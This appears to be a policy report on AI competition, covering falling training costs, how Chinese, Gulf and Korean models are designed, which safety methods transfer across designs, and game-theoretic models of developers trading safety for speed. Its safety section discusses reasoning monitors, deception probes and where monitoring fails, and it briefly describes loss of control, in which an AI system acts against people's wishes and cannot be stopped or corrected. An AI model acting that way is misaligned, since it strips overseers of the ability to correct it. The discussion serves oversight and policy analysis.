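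Small models are now cheap to train from scratch. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters for about $6,900 on RTX 5090s, which are consumer graphics cards. Its performance came close to that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Alibaba released in 2024. The $6,900 covers only the computing time for the final run, not salaries or earlier experiments. By the same accounting, Luo and colleagues estimate that Meta's somewhat larger Llama 3.2 3B cost more than $1.5 million. Puro-2B cost less to train from scratch than EngGPT2 cost to fine-tune, so the cost of a model can depend more on how capable the developer wants it to be than on whether it is trained from scratch or fine-tuned.

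### What lowers the barrier

Published methods spare later developers much of the search for what works. Even limited information about a model can be enough to build a similar one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less computing power.

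Researchers also carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs, for instance from OpenAI to Mistral. Epoch AI doubts that this favours followers much, because people and ideas also move towards the richest laboratories. Copying doesn't remove the need for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

Released weights let a new developer skip the most expensive step. The best open models that fit on a single consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

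Running a model has also become cheaper. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that it falls five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. Mozilla reports that the lowest price for a model at the level of GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. The rate depends on the task and the period. Prices can also rise, as when DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output in August 2026.

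Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two- and fiftyfold. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study with a slower estimate of two- to sixfold a year. A higher estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which considers only the model that has reached each level of capability with the least computing power so far.

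The estimates vary so much because few models have both a known training cost and a comparable score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured the fall directly and got estimates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. It calls the method "quite unreliable".

It is also unclear how much of the gain reaches a small developer, because some improvements work better in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which switching from an older design to a modern transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If this pattern holds for real models, whose training runs are millions of times larger, estimates based on the biggest runs overstate what a newcomer gains. A newcomer can benefit more easily from better training data, the other main source of progress, especially when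 a stronger model writes the data.

### What keeps the barrier high

Costs at the frontier are rising. The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

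Developers with enough money cannot always buy the chips they need. Export controls restrict which chips Chinese developers can import, and domestic suppliers lag behind. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Power is a much larger obstacle for a frontier laboratory than for a project like Apertus. The Swiss training run would draw about 2.3 megawatts for three months, while a one-gigawatt site draws more than 400 times as much. Chatham House thinks energy could plausibly become the main bottleneck by 2030, even for the United States. Countries with cheap electricity would then have something to bargain with.

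Skilled people are scarce too, and they tend to go where they can get the most pay and computing power. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Britain produced DeepMind, but Google bought it in 2014.

### The frontier and a fixed level of capability

Reaching the frontier takes more computing power every year, while reaching any fixed level of capability takes less. If each year frontier training runs grow fivefold and the computing power needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold, then a year from now a developer could match today's frontier with a fiftieth of the computing power the leaders will be using by then.

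Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs in 2025. That is about 15 times the Swiss run. If the requirement falls r-fold a year, the number of years until a run of the Swiss size is enough is

t = log 15 / log r

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the wait t is 1.2 years. It is eight months if the compute falls fiftyfold a year and almost four years if it falls twofold. The wait would be longer if smaller training runs gain less from new methods. At any of these rates, though, more organisations would be able to train such a model within a few years, even if the same few companies still trained the most capable models.

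*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that once a small cluster of chips is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments can no longer find such projects by watching large data centres. If a single consumer GPU were enough, controls on computing power would probably stop working completely. Rules based on computing power already miss smaller projects. EngGPT2 and the first Apertus were both trained with less than the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act adds obligations for systemic risk.

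Falling training costs matter most for capabilities that no model with public weights has, since nobody needs to retrain a model whose weights are public. When a developer keeps a model's weights private and filters dangerous answers, as Anthropic does with advanced hacking, other developers can copy less of that capability through distillation, which means training their own models on the model's answers. They then have to develop the capability themselves, and how soon they can do so depends more on the cost of training.

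## How the regional ecosystems differ in design and aims

Developers across regions differ more in what they want their models for than in how they build them. Almost every leading language model with a published design is a transformer, though developers have changed it in some ways because of the chips they could get. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the design of their strongest models, so this comparison relies mainly on open-weight models.

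### Sparse models and slower chips

DeepSeek V3 is the clearest case of a chip limit changing a model's design. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 with slower links to comply with US export rules. The links between H800s in the same machine carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900 (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*).

Slow links are a particular problem for a mixture of experts, because the experts sit on different chips and each token has to travel to the experts chosen for it. In DeepSeek's example, eight machines each hold 32 of a layer's 256 experts, and a small component called the router picks eight experts for every token. If those eight were all on different machines, the token would cross the network between machines eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited the router to experts on at most four machines per token.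 The token then crosses the network at most four times, and the links inside each machine pass it on to the right chips. This halves the worst-case traffic between machines but makes some combinations of experts impossible.

The rule lasted one generation of models. DeepSeek dropped it in V4 and redesigned how it divides the model among chips, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

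Sparsity appeals to any developer who wants to save computing power. Training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, roughly a tenth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its parameters on every token. Google researchers had built sparse language models years before the export controls. Developers in other countries also build them, including LG in South Korea, which can buy NVIDIA's best chips.

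| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek, China | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% |
| Xing 4 | China Telecom, China | 285 billion | 17 billion | 6% |
| K2-Horizon (largest) | MBZUAI, UAE | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6% |
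| K-EXAONE | LG, South Korea | 236 billion | 23 billion | 10% |

The largest Chinese models have become sparser. V3 used 8 of its 256 experts on each token, while V4 Pro uses 6 of 384. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

### Cheaper attention

Standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek V4 reduces this work in three steps:

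1. The model merges the stored keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. Each entry draws on eight tokens, so that neighbouring entries overlap.
2. For each new token, a small scoring network estimates how relevant each earlier entry is.
3. V4 Pro keeps the 1,024 entries with the highest scores and computes attention over only those, plus the last 128 tokens in uncompressed form.

In a text of a million tokens, the first step leaves 250,000 entries. The scoring network scores all of them using very low-precision arithmetic, but the more computationally intensive attention step reads only about 0.4 per cent of them. These layers alternate with others that merge 128 tokens at a time and read all of the roughly 7,800 resulting entries. At this length, V4 Pro needs 27 per cent as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10 per cent as much memory for keys and values.

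The saving could make the model somewhat less accurate, because the scoring network may skip an entry that contains an important detail. V4 Pro did badly on the long-text test that Mozilla reported, but that result doesn't show which part of the model was responsible.

In its report, DeepSeek says it made the change because long documents and long chains of reasoning require so many computing resources. Every developer faces that problem, so there is less reason to attribute V4's attention mechanism to export controls than there is to attribute V3's routing rule to them.

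### Models for Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C multiplies large matrices quickly but is relatively weak at other calculations and at fetching data from memory. China Telecom took this into account when it designed Xing 4, which it trained on 8,192 of these chips. The technical report, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), compares a 60-layer version with one that has 45 wider layers. Every layer adds small steps between the large matrix multiplications, so the version with fewer layers made better use of the chip's fast matrix multiplication. It trained about 10 per cent faster, and China Telecom chose it. Xing 4 still uses DeepSeek's attention methods.

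To design its Pangu model, Huawei simulated about 10,000 configurations on an earlier Ascend chip and looked for the one that would train and run fastest (*Pangu Ultra MoE*, 2025). The chosen design has 61 layers and 256 experts per layer, of which eight work on each token, the same numbers as DeepSeek V3. The vectors that pass between Pangu's layers are 7 per cent longer than V3's. The search was likely to end up near V3, because Huawei had already settled on about 700 billion parameters and on DeepSeek's latent attention. Even so, the design needed to differ only slightly from V3's to suit a very different chip.

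Chinese chips have done better at running finished models than at training new ones. In December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives a speed of about 138 tokens a second for each request, after a typical wait of 277 milliseconds. DeepSeek measured these figures over two hours in which most of the input was already in its cache, so a new document would take longer. The same code runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, so its users can keep both suppliers.

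Training on Ascend is less advanced at DeepSeek. The Shenzhen government said in a post that a team including Huawei used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to complete V4 Pro's post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and safety rules (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). Industry sources say DeepSeek also plans to train its V5 model on Ascend chips (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*), possibly in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). DeepSeek is reportedly influencing the design of Huawei's future chips as well (Hess, 2026, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*). If these reports are right, Chinese models and chips could become more specialised for each other, which would widen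 the differences between the two ecosystems.

Switching to Huawei's Ascend chips takes a lot of work for an ordinary user. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes setting up two systems based on DeepSeek V4 Flash on 16 Ascend chips. Yu had to change the supplier's software in twelve places and switch off several features that would have made it faster. DeepSeek's newly published code may spare others some of this effort. Users outside China could face the same problems, since Huawei has begun to offer Ascend 950 computing abroad.

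### World models

A world model would be a larger departure from current designs. A language model predicts the next token of a text, while a world model predicts what will happen next in a physical setting, usually from video or sensor data and a proposed action. A robot can use a world model to plan by predicting the results of several actions, taking the one that should bring it closest to its goal, and repeating this from its new position.

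Chatham House notes that a growing number of European start-ups are turning from language models to world models. Companies outside Europe are building them too. In China, Baidu launched one in November 2026 to train robotaxis in simulated environments. World models can still use transformers. Meta's V-JEPA 2, for example, uses them both to turn video into an internal representation and to predict how that representation will change.

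### How far designs converge

The K2-Horizon models show how little a country's political alignment determines the designs it uses. The United Arab Emirates has moved closer to the United States on AI, but the Emirati university MBZUAI borrowed heavily from Chinese developers when it built the models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that three of the six copy the depth, width and attention heads of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and two others use DeepSeek-style experts. MBZUAI also made its own changes, such as a form of attention that chooses among experts, but it kept the transformer architecture in all six.

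### What each ecosystem wants

The leading American laboratories want to build AI that equals or surpasses people at most kinds of work. OpenAI's charter says it aims to build systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The US government treats AI leadership as a matter of national security, and wants to sell the technology to trusted allies and keep advanced chips from rivals.

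American developers disagree about how to release their models. Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model because of what it could do, while Meta and NVIDIA release open weights. Chatham House cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as an example of how defence needs can pressure companies to lower their safety standards.

China's official policy puts more emphasis on using AI widely. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. But China also appears to have been working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with human-level reasoning, since 2017. Chatham House concludes that only the United States and China seek to dominate frontier AI.

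Some Chinese laboratories have much the same aims as American ones. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek describe V3 and its competitors as "further narrowing the gap towards Artificial General Intelligence". DeepSeek's V4 report looks ahead to online learning, in which a model would keep learning while in use.

Open release encourages wide use and supports the Chinese chip industry. DeepSeek published its code for Ascend chips to help more teams run models on Chinese hardware, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times.

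The European Union wants trustworthy AI that reflects democratic values, and it wants to depend less on foreign suppliers. These aims can conflict. The EU has delayed and weakened parts of its AI Act because member states feared the rules would hold back European companies. Chatham House finds that Europe increasingly sees control of infrastructure, rather than rule-making, as the main source of power. Mistral has criticised a "religious" obsession with AGI, yet presents itself as a frontier company.

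Britain plans to combine public computing power, private domestic data centres and computing power from foreign partners. Chatham House considers a fully home-grown system unrealistic for Britain. The start-up Cosine evidently disagrees, since it hopes to train a frontier model on a British supercomputer.

The Gulf states are investing mainly in infrastructure. The United Arab Emirates has committed $200 billion to it and will host a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi as part of OpenAI's Stargate project. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, has a much smaller effort with a different aim. The university published K2-Horizon's weights along with 380 intermediate checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of training data, far more than most developers release. Saudi Arabia says it wants independence from both American and Chinese AI and is paying for Arabic models, but Huawei supplies cloud services to its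 government.

South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025. Its lead strategist wants the country to control every layer of the AI stack and be free from what he calls the "neo-imperialism" of the contest between the United States and China. The country is still far from this goal, as its A.X K1 model uses a Chinese design and American chips. Japan has chosen to combine suppliers, according to Chatham House. It uses NVIDIA chips and American cloud services, works with SoftBank on infrastructure, and invests in Japanese-language models for government. One motive is its shrinking workforce. India concentrates on healthcare, farming and its many languages.

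### Which safety methods transfer

Tests of behaviour transfer most easily between designs, because the tester only has to send questions and judge the answers. One of Yu's two systems, running on Huawei chips, used a DeepSeek model to grade twenty models' answers to tens of thousands of questions about values and safety. The same test worked for all twenty, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large and Kimi K2.

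Countries differ in what they count as a good answer from an AI model. Many governments want AI that matches national values, and for some of them this includes controlling what a model says about politics. A model that refuses to discuss a protest could pass a test in one country and fail it in another. Refusals to help build a biological weapon are easier to compare across countries.

A test on one kind of chip may also miss faults that appear on another. In Yu's second system, a medical image model, the software that divided the model between groups of chips wrongly collapsed several parallel streams of information into one midway through the model. The output was wrong, but no error message appeared. After repairs, the model's scores matched or exceeded those of the reference version. A developer that tests a model on NVIDIA hardware should therefore repeat at least some of the safety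 tests on Ascend before offering it there.

Test results for open-weight models are easier to check later. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which used LG's K-EXAONE and Google's Gemini to simulate survey answers, points out that researchers can keep a fixed copy of open weights and rerun it indefinitely. A company can change a hosted model at any time, after which old safety results may no longer apply.

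Safety training relies on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which work much the same way for any language model. The results still need checking in each model, because developers assemble their models differently. DeepSeek trains separate specialists for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then distils them into a single model. MBZUAI merges the weights of five specialists, which takes a few minutes and keeps most of what each one learned. If merging removes a safety behaviour, tests run before the merge won't reveal the loss.

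Methods that examine a model's internals depend much more on access. A probe, for example, is a small classifier trained to recognise something like deception from a model's internal activity. Outside researchers can build one for DeepSeek V4 or K2-Horizon because they can download the weights, but they need the company's help to build one for Claude or GPT models. K2-Horizon's checkpoints also let researchers look for the stage of training at which a behaviour first appeared.

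A probe built for one model won't normally work on another, and new designs create extra work for researchers. Researchers often study attention to see which earlier words influenced an answer. In the most heavily compressed layers of DeepSeek V4, attention shows only which block of 128 tokens influenced the answer. The model's compression weights hold some information about which tokens in the block mattered, but researchers need new tools to use it. V4 also passes four parallel streams of information between its layers instead of the usual one, and Kimi K3 lets its layers draw directly on the output of much earlier layers. A method that assumes the standard design would need changes for both models.

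Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the model writes its steps in words, the monitor has access to them, and they reflect what the model is really doing. Reasoning models from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates all write out steps, so the method doesn't depend on the country or the chip. It may not work for a world model that plans by predicting internal representations, since there may be no text to read.

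More efficient attention lets models work on longer tasks, which makes this kind of monitoring harder in practice. At the speed DeepSeek reports, V4.1 Flash would write a million tokens in about two hours. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to get through them, so most of the checking would have to be automatic.

### How the aims affect risk

The Gulf's investment in data centres creates new targets. In early 2026 Iran targeted American-owned data centres in the region, partly to undermine its neighbours' plans for AI. Chatham House expects some customers who leave established suppliers for greater independence to adopt less mature systems with more security weaknesses, although this risk should shrink as the new suppliers grow.

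The main concern about a race to build superhuman AI is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can no longer stop or correct it. An application-first strategy, such as China's official one, reduces this risk only slightly if others continue to advance the frontier. India's focus on farming and healthcare, for example, does not delay the next American model. The strategy has some effect because a country that uses its chips to run existing models has fewer left to train more capable ones.

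China's choice matters more because its laboratories are much closer to the frontier. But those laboratories still pursue general AI, whatever the official emphasis. Many applications also give AI more freedom to act. China Telecom trains Xing 4 to carry out long tasks with software tools, and MBZUAI's training data for K2-Horizon covers browsing the web and delegating work to other agents. Meeting China's adoption target for agents would therefore put into use many more systems that can act without a person approving each step.

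Wide use also creates more opportunities for failure. If each of n deployed systems has a small chance p of a serious failure in a given year, a country can expect about n × p such failures a year. With ten times as many systems and half the failure rate, it would expect five times as many failures. Most would probably be limited, such as a wrongly refused benefit or a deleted database, and people could learn from them. The danger of losing control would grow if agents ran critical services, or if organisations came to depend on them too heavily to switch them off.

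An application-first strategy therefore mostly moves risk to deployment. It reduces the risk of loss of control only if it holds back a developer that would otherwise have advanced the frontier, and there is little sign of this in China. Deployment risks are easier to manage in one respect, because a hospital, for example, can test a system for a particular job, limit what it can do, and keep staff who could work without it. But thousands of hospitals, banks and public offices would each have to take these precautions, and many have no AI specialists of their own.

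## How more competitors change the incentive to be careful

Developers that compete to be first can gain time by doing less safety work. How much a new competitor adds to this temptation depends mainly on how close the leaders are and how much a developer loses by not finishing first. Most research on this uses mathematical models, because outsiders rarely learn why a company ran one safety test and skipped another.

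### A race between several teams

Many later papers build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hits every team.

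A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − D. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works safely with probability s. Overtaking is not worth the risk when

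(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, or s ≤ D/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses a safety level of min(1, D/e), where D is its lead. If e = 1 and the lead is 0.3, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If e = 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6.

The overall risk is an average over all the leads that chance could produce. With n teams, the probability that the lead is larger than D is (1 − D/μ)ⁿ. When μ is at least e, averaging the leader's safety over these leads gives a disaster risk of

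1 − [μ/(e(n+1))] · [1 − (1 − e/μ)^(n+1)]

Armstrong and colleagues give this formula in a slightly different form. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 42 per cent for two teams and 67 per cent for five. With e = 0.5, it is 23 per cent for two teams and 45 per cent for five. More teams raise the risk because the top teams tend to be closer together. The average lead is μ/(n+1), which falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

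Enmity between teams matters about as much as the number of teams. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 are roughly as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1, so making it less bad to lose could offset the effect of three extra competitors.

### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows even that. For μ = 2, their formulas give these risks:

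| Enmity | Teams | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In these examples, teams that know more take more risks. A team that learns it is almost level with its rival has a strong reason to cut safety a little, and the rival then has a strong reason to do the same. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own.

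More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3.0 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. Only teams that know they are weak take risks in this case, and the winner among five teams is unlikely to be weak.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that the warning about public information depends on how much luck the race involves. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. In theirs, a state with performance k₁ beats one with performance k₂ with probability

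e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, and a 99 per cent chance if m is 10.

Disclosing capabilities can show that one state has a comfortable lead, in which case both compete less, or that the two are nearly tied, in which case both cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except in highly decisive races, where the danger from near ties outweighs the benefit of revealing a comfortable lead. In their historical example, the atomic bomb, the United States favoured speed over safety partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

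Hidden progress also makes restraint harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms, each of which can slow down as long as the other does. A firm whose new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain by secretly speeding up. AI developers do have hidden periods like this, including the weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview.

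Developers can already see from public benchmarks that the leading models are close together, so much of the harm from revealing a tie may have happened already. Disclosing unreleased models would give rivals new information and help them check whether others are holding back.

### One winner

In the original model, one team wins the whole prize. Today several companies sell competing AI systems, and customers can switch between them. A developer that comes second can still earn money, which lowers its enmity.

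*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) calculates how much sharing the prize would help. In their version, every developer promises to give a share of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and all the developers value those causes as much as their own profits, an enmity of 1 has the same effect on safety as an enmity of 0.5 would without the promise. For five teams with μ = 2 and public capabilities, this would cut the risk from 67 to 45 per cent.

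The assumption of a single winner is more plausible for a future AI that gives its owner lasting control over everyone else. The assumption also means that only the winner's precautions affect the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is more dangerous if the loser's precautions affect the risk too.

### Safety that slows work

In the model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. A month of testing does delay release by a month, but work that makes an AI system follow instructions also makes it a better product. Unsafe products can also lose customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) includes this possibility in a game where developers repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work. With the paper's standard values, a developer facing a safe rival earns 1 point a round by being safe, and 2.4 by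 being unsafe if nobody notices. If customers abandon an unsafe product whenever they find out, being unsafe earns less on average in that round than being safe once the chance of discovery passes 58 per cent. A large prize for finishing first could still make unsafe work worthwhile.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, adding firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. A firm with more resources can spend more on both speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner in the model, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. Limiting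 computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few firms.

### New entrants as capable as old ones

The original model draws every team's capability from the same range, so a new entrant is on average as good as an existing one. Most real newcomers are much weaker. If capabilities are public, a weak newcomer makes no difference, because the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. Suppose e is 1, the leader has a capability of 2 and the second team has 1.4. The leader's safety is then 0.6. A newcomer with a capability of 1 changes nothing, but one with 1.8 cuts the leader's safety to 0.2.

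By this reasoning, one more laboratory near the frontier adds more pressure than dozens of national projects that adapt older models.

A developer that is far behind can still be dangerous if it badly wants to avoid losing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of this work as finding that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

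Differences between developers can also make safe behaviour spread. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers, each competing with its neighbours in a network. When all developers had similar connections, unsafe behaviour spread in short races even where everyone would have been better off behaving safely. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, this happens when unsafe work carries a 33 to 78 per cent chance of disaster. Unsafe behaviour was much less common in networks where a few developers had many connections and most had few. The simulations varied connections rather than capability, so they support only part of the case that an unequal industry is safer.

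### Whether greater danger slows the race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a very large danger would not make every sensible developer stop, because a catastrophe would hurt those that stopped as well as those that did not.

A simplified calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose a rival is certain to go ahead, with a probability q of causing a catastrophe that would cost each developer L. If a second developer joins the race, the probability becomes p, and the developer gains an expected prize of W. Joining gives it W − pL, and staying out gives it −qL. It does better by joining when

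W > (p − q)L

Tan's argument assumes that joining adds nothing to the risk, so p equals q and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. But even a small difference between p and q can change the decision. If the expected prize is worth 10 and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, the developer should stay out if joining raises the risk from 20 to 22 per cent. The argument is therefore most convincing for a developer that would barely affect what its rivals do.

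In a related model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, once there are more than a certain number of firms, each one keeps racing even though it expects the arrival of human-level AI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". But if one firm in the model can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors slow down too.

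In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger can restrain a race when firms can respond to each other. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster becomes possible, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. At low risk the firms race, at intermediate risk they may either race or pace themselves, and at high risk racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium.

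In this model, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. Both firms do better by advancing only as fast as safety does than by racing if the effective yearly risk of disaster is above (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. For example, if joint progress at full speed raises profits by 20 per cent a year and safety advances at half that speed, the threshold is 10 per cent a year. Even when the risk is above this threshold, one firm may still race because it would gain at its rival's expense.

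This model's results differ from Tan's because a firm that pauses can reduce the danger and influence its rival, whereas Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival won't stop. Tan also describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players decide before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of moving first.

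Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can each deploy a product now or test it privately and decide later. Deploying early wins customers but shows the rival whether the technology is safe. If private testing is not very informative, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk, even when their joint profits would be higher if both deployed.

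Firms are more likely to deploy prematurely when their technologies are similar. A firm gains most from being early if its rival's product is also safe, since a rival with an unsafe product would have to leave the market anyway. If one firm's product is safe, a similar product is more likely to be safe too. The wide use of a few designs could therefore increase the pressure to release early.

### How three laboratories might differ from two

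*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of adding a laboratory. The model covers the period between AI automating programming and AI surpassing human scientists in every field. Each of N laboratories chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research.

A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

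Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. Nr grows with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and N − 1 is the number of rivals it could beat to the prize. With three laboratories the sum is 8.3 per cent. If all three followed a shared rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would accept a delay for a reduction of only 0.25 per cent.

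| Laboratories | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures are not forecasts. The 75 per cent risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, but it also depends on the table's assumption that the industry's total hazard at any given pace is the same however many laboratories there are. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, each may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

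Sharing research could weaken the effect of having more competitors. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, though, laboratories often publish late and leave out important methods, and foreign rivals can also use what they publish.

### Race games with people and language models

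Experiments can test whether people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

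The player who was ahead at the end won a prize but might suffer a setback. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The experiment did not support its preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and a separate measure of their taste for risk did not predict their choices.

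The payoffs in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) suggest one reason a player might be less careful than a rival. In a nine-round race, a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the winner has only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, and expects about 99 points. Two players who always choose Safe get 59 each. The best response to a careful rival is to be slightly less careful, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

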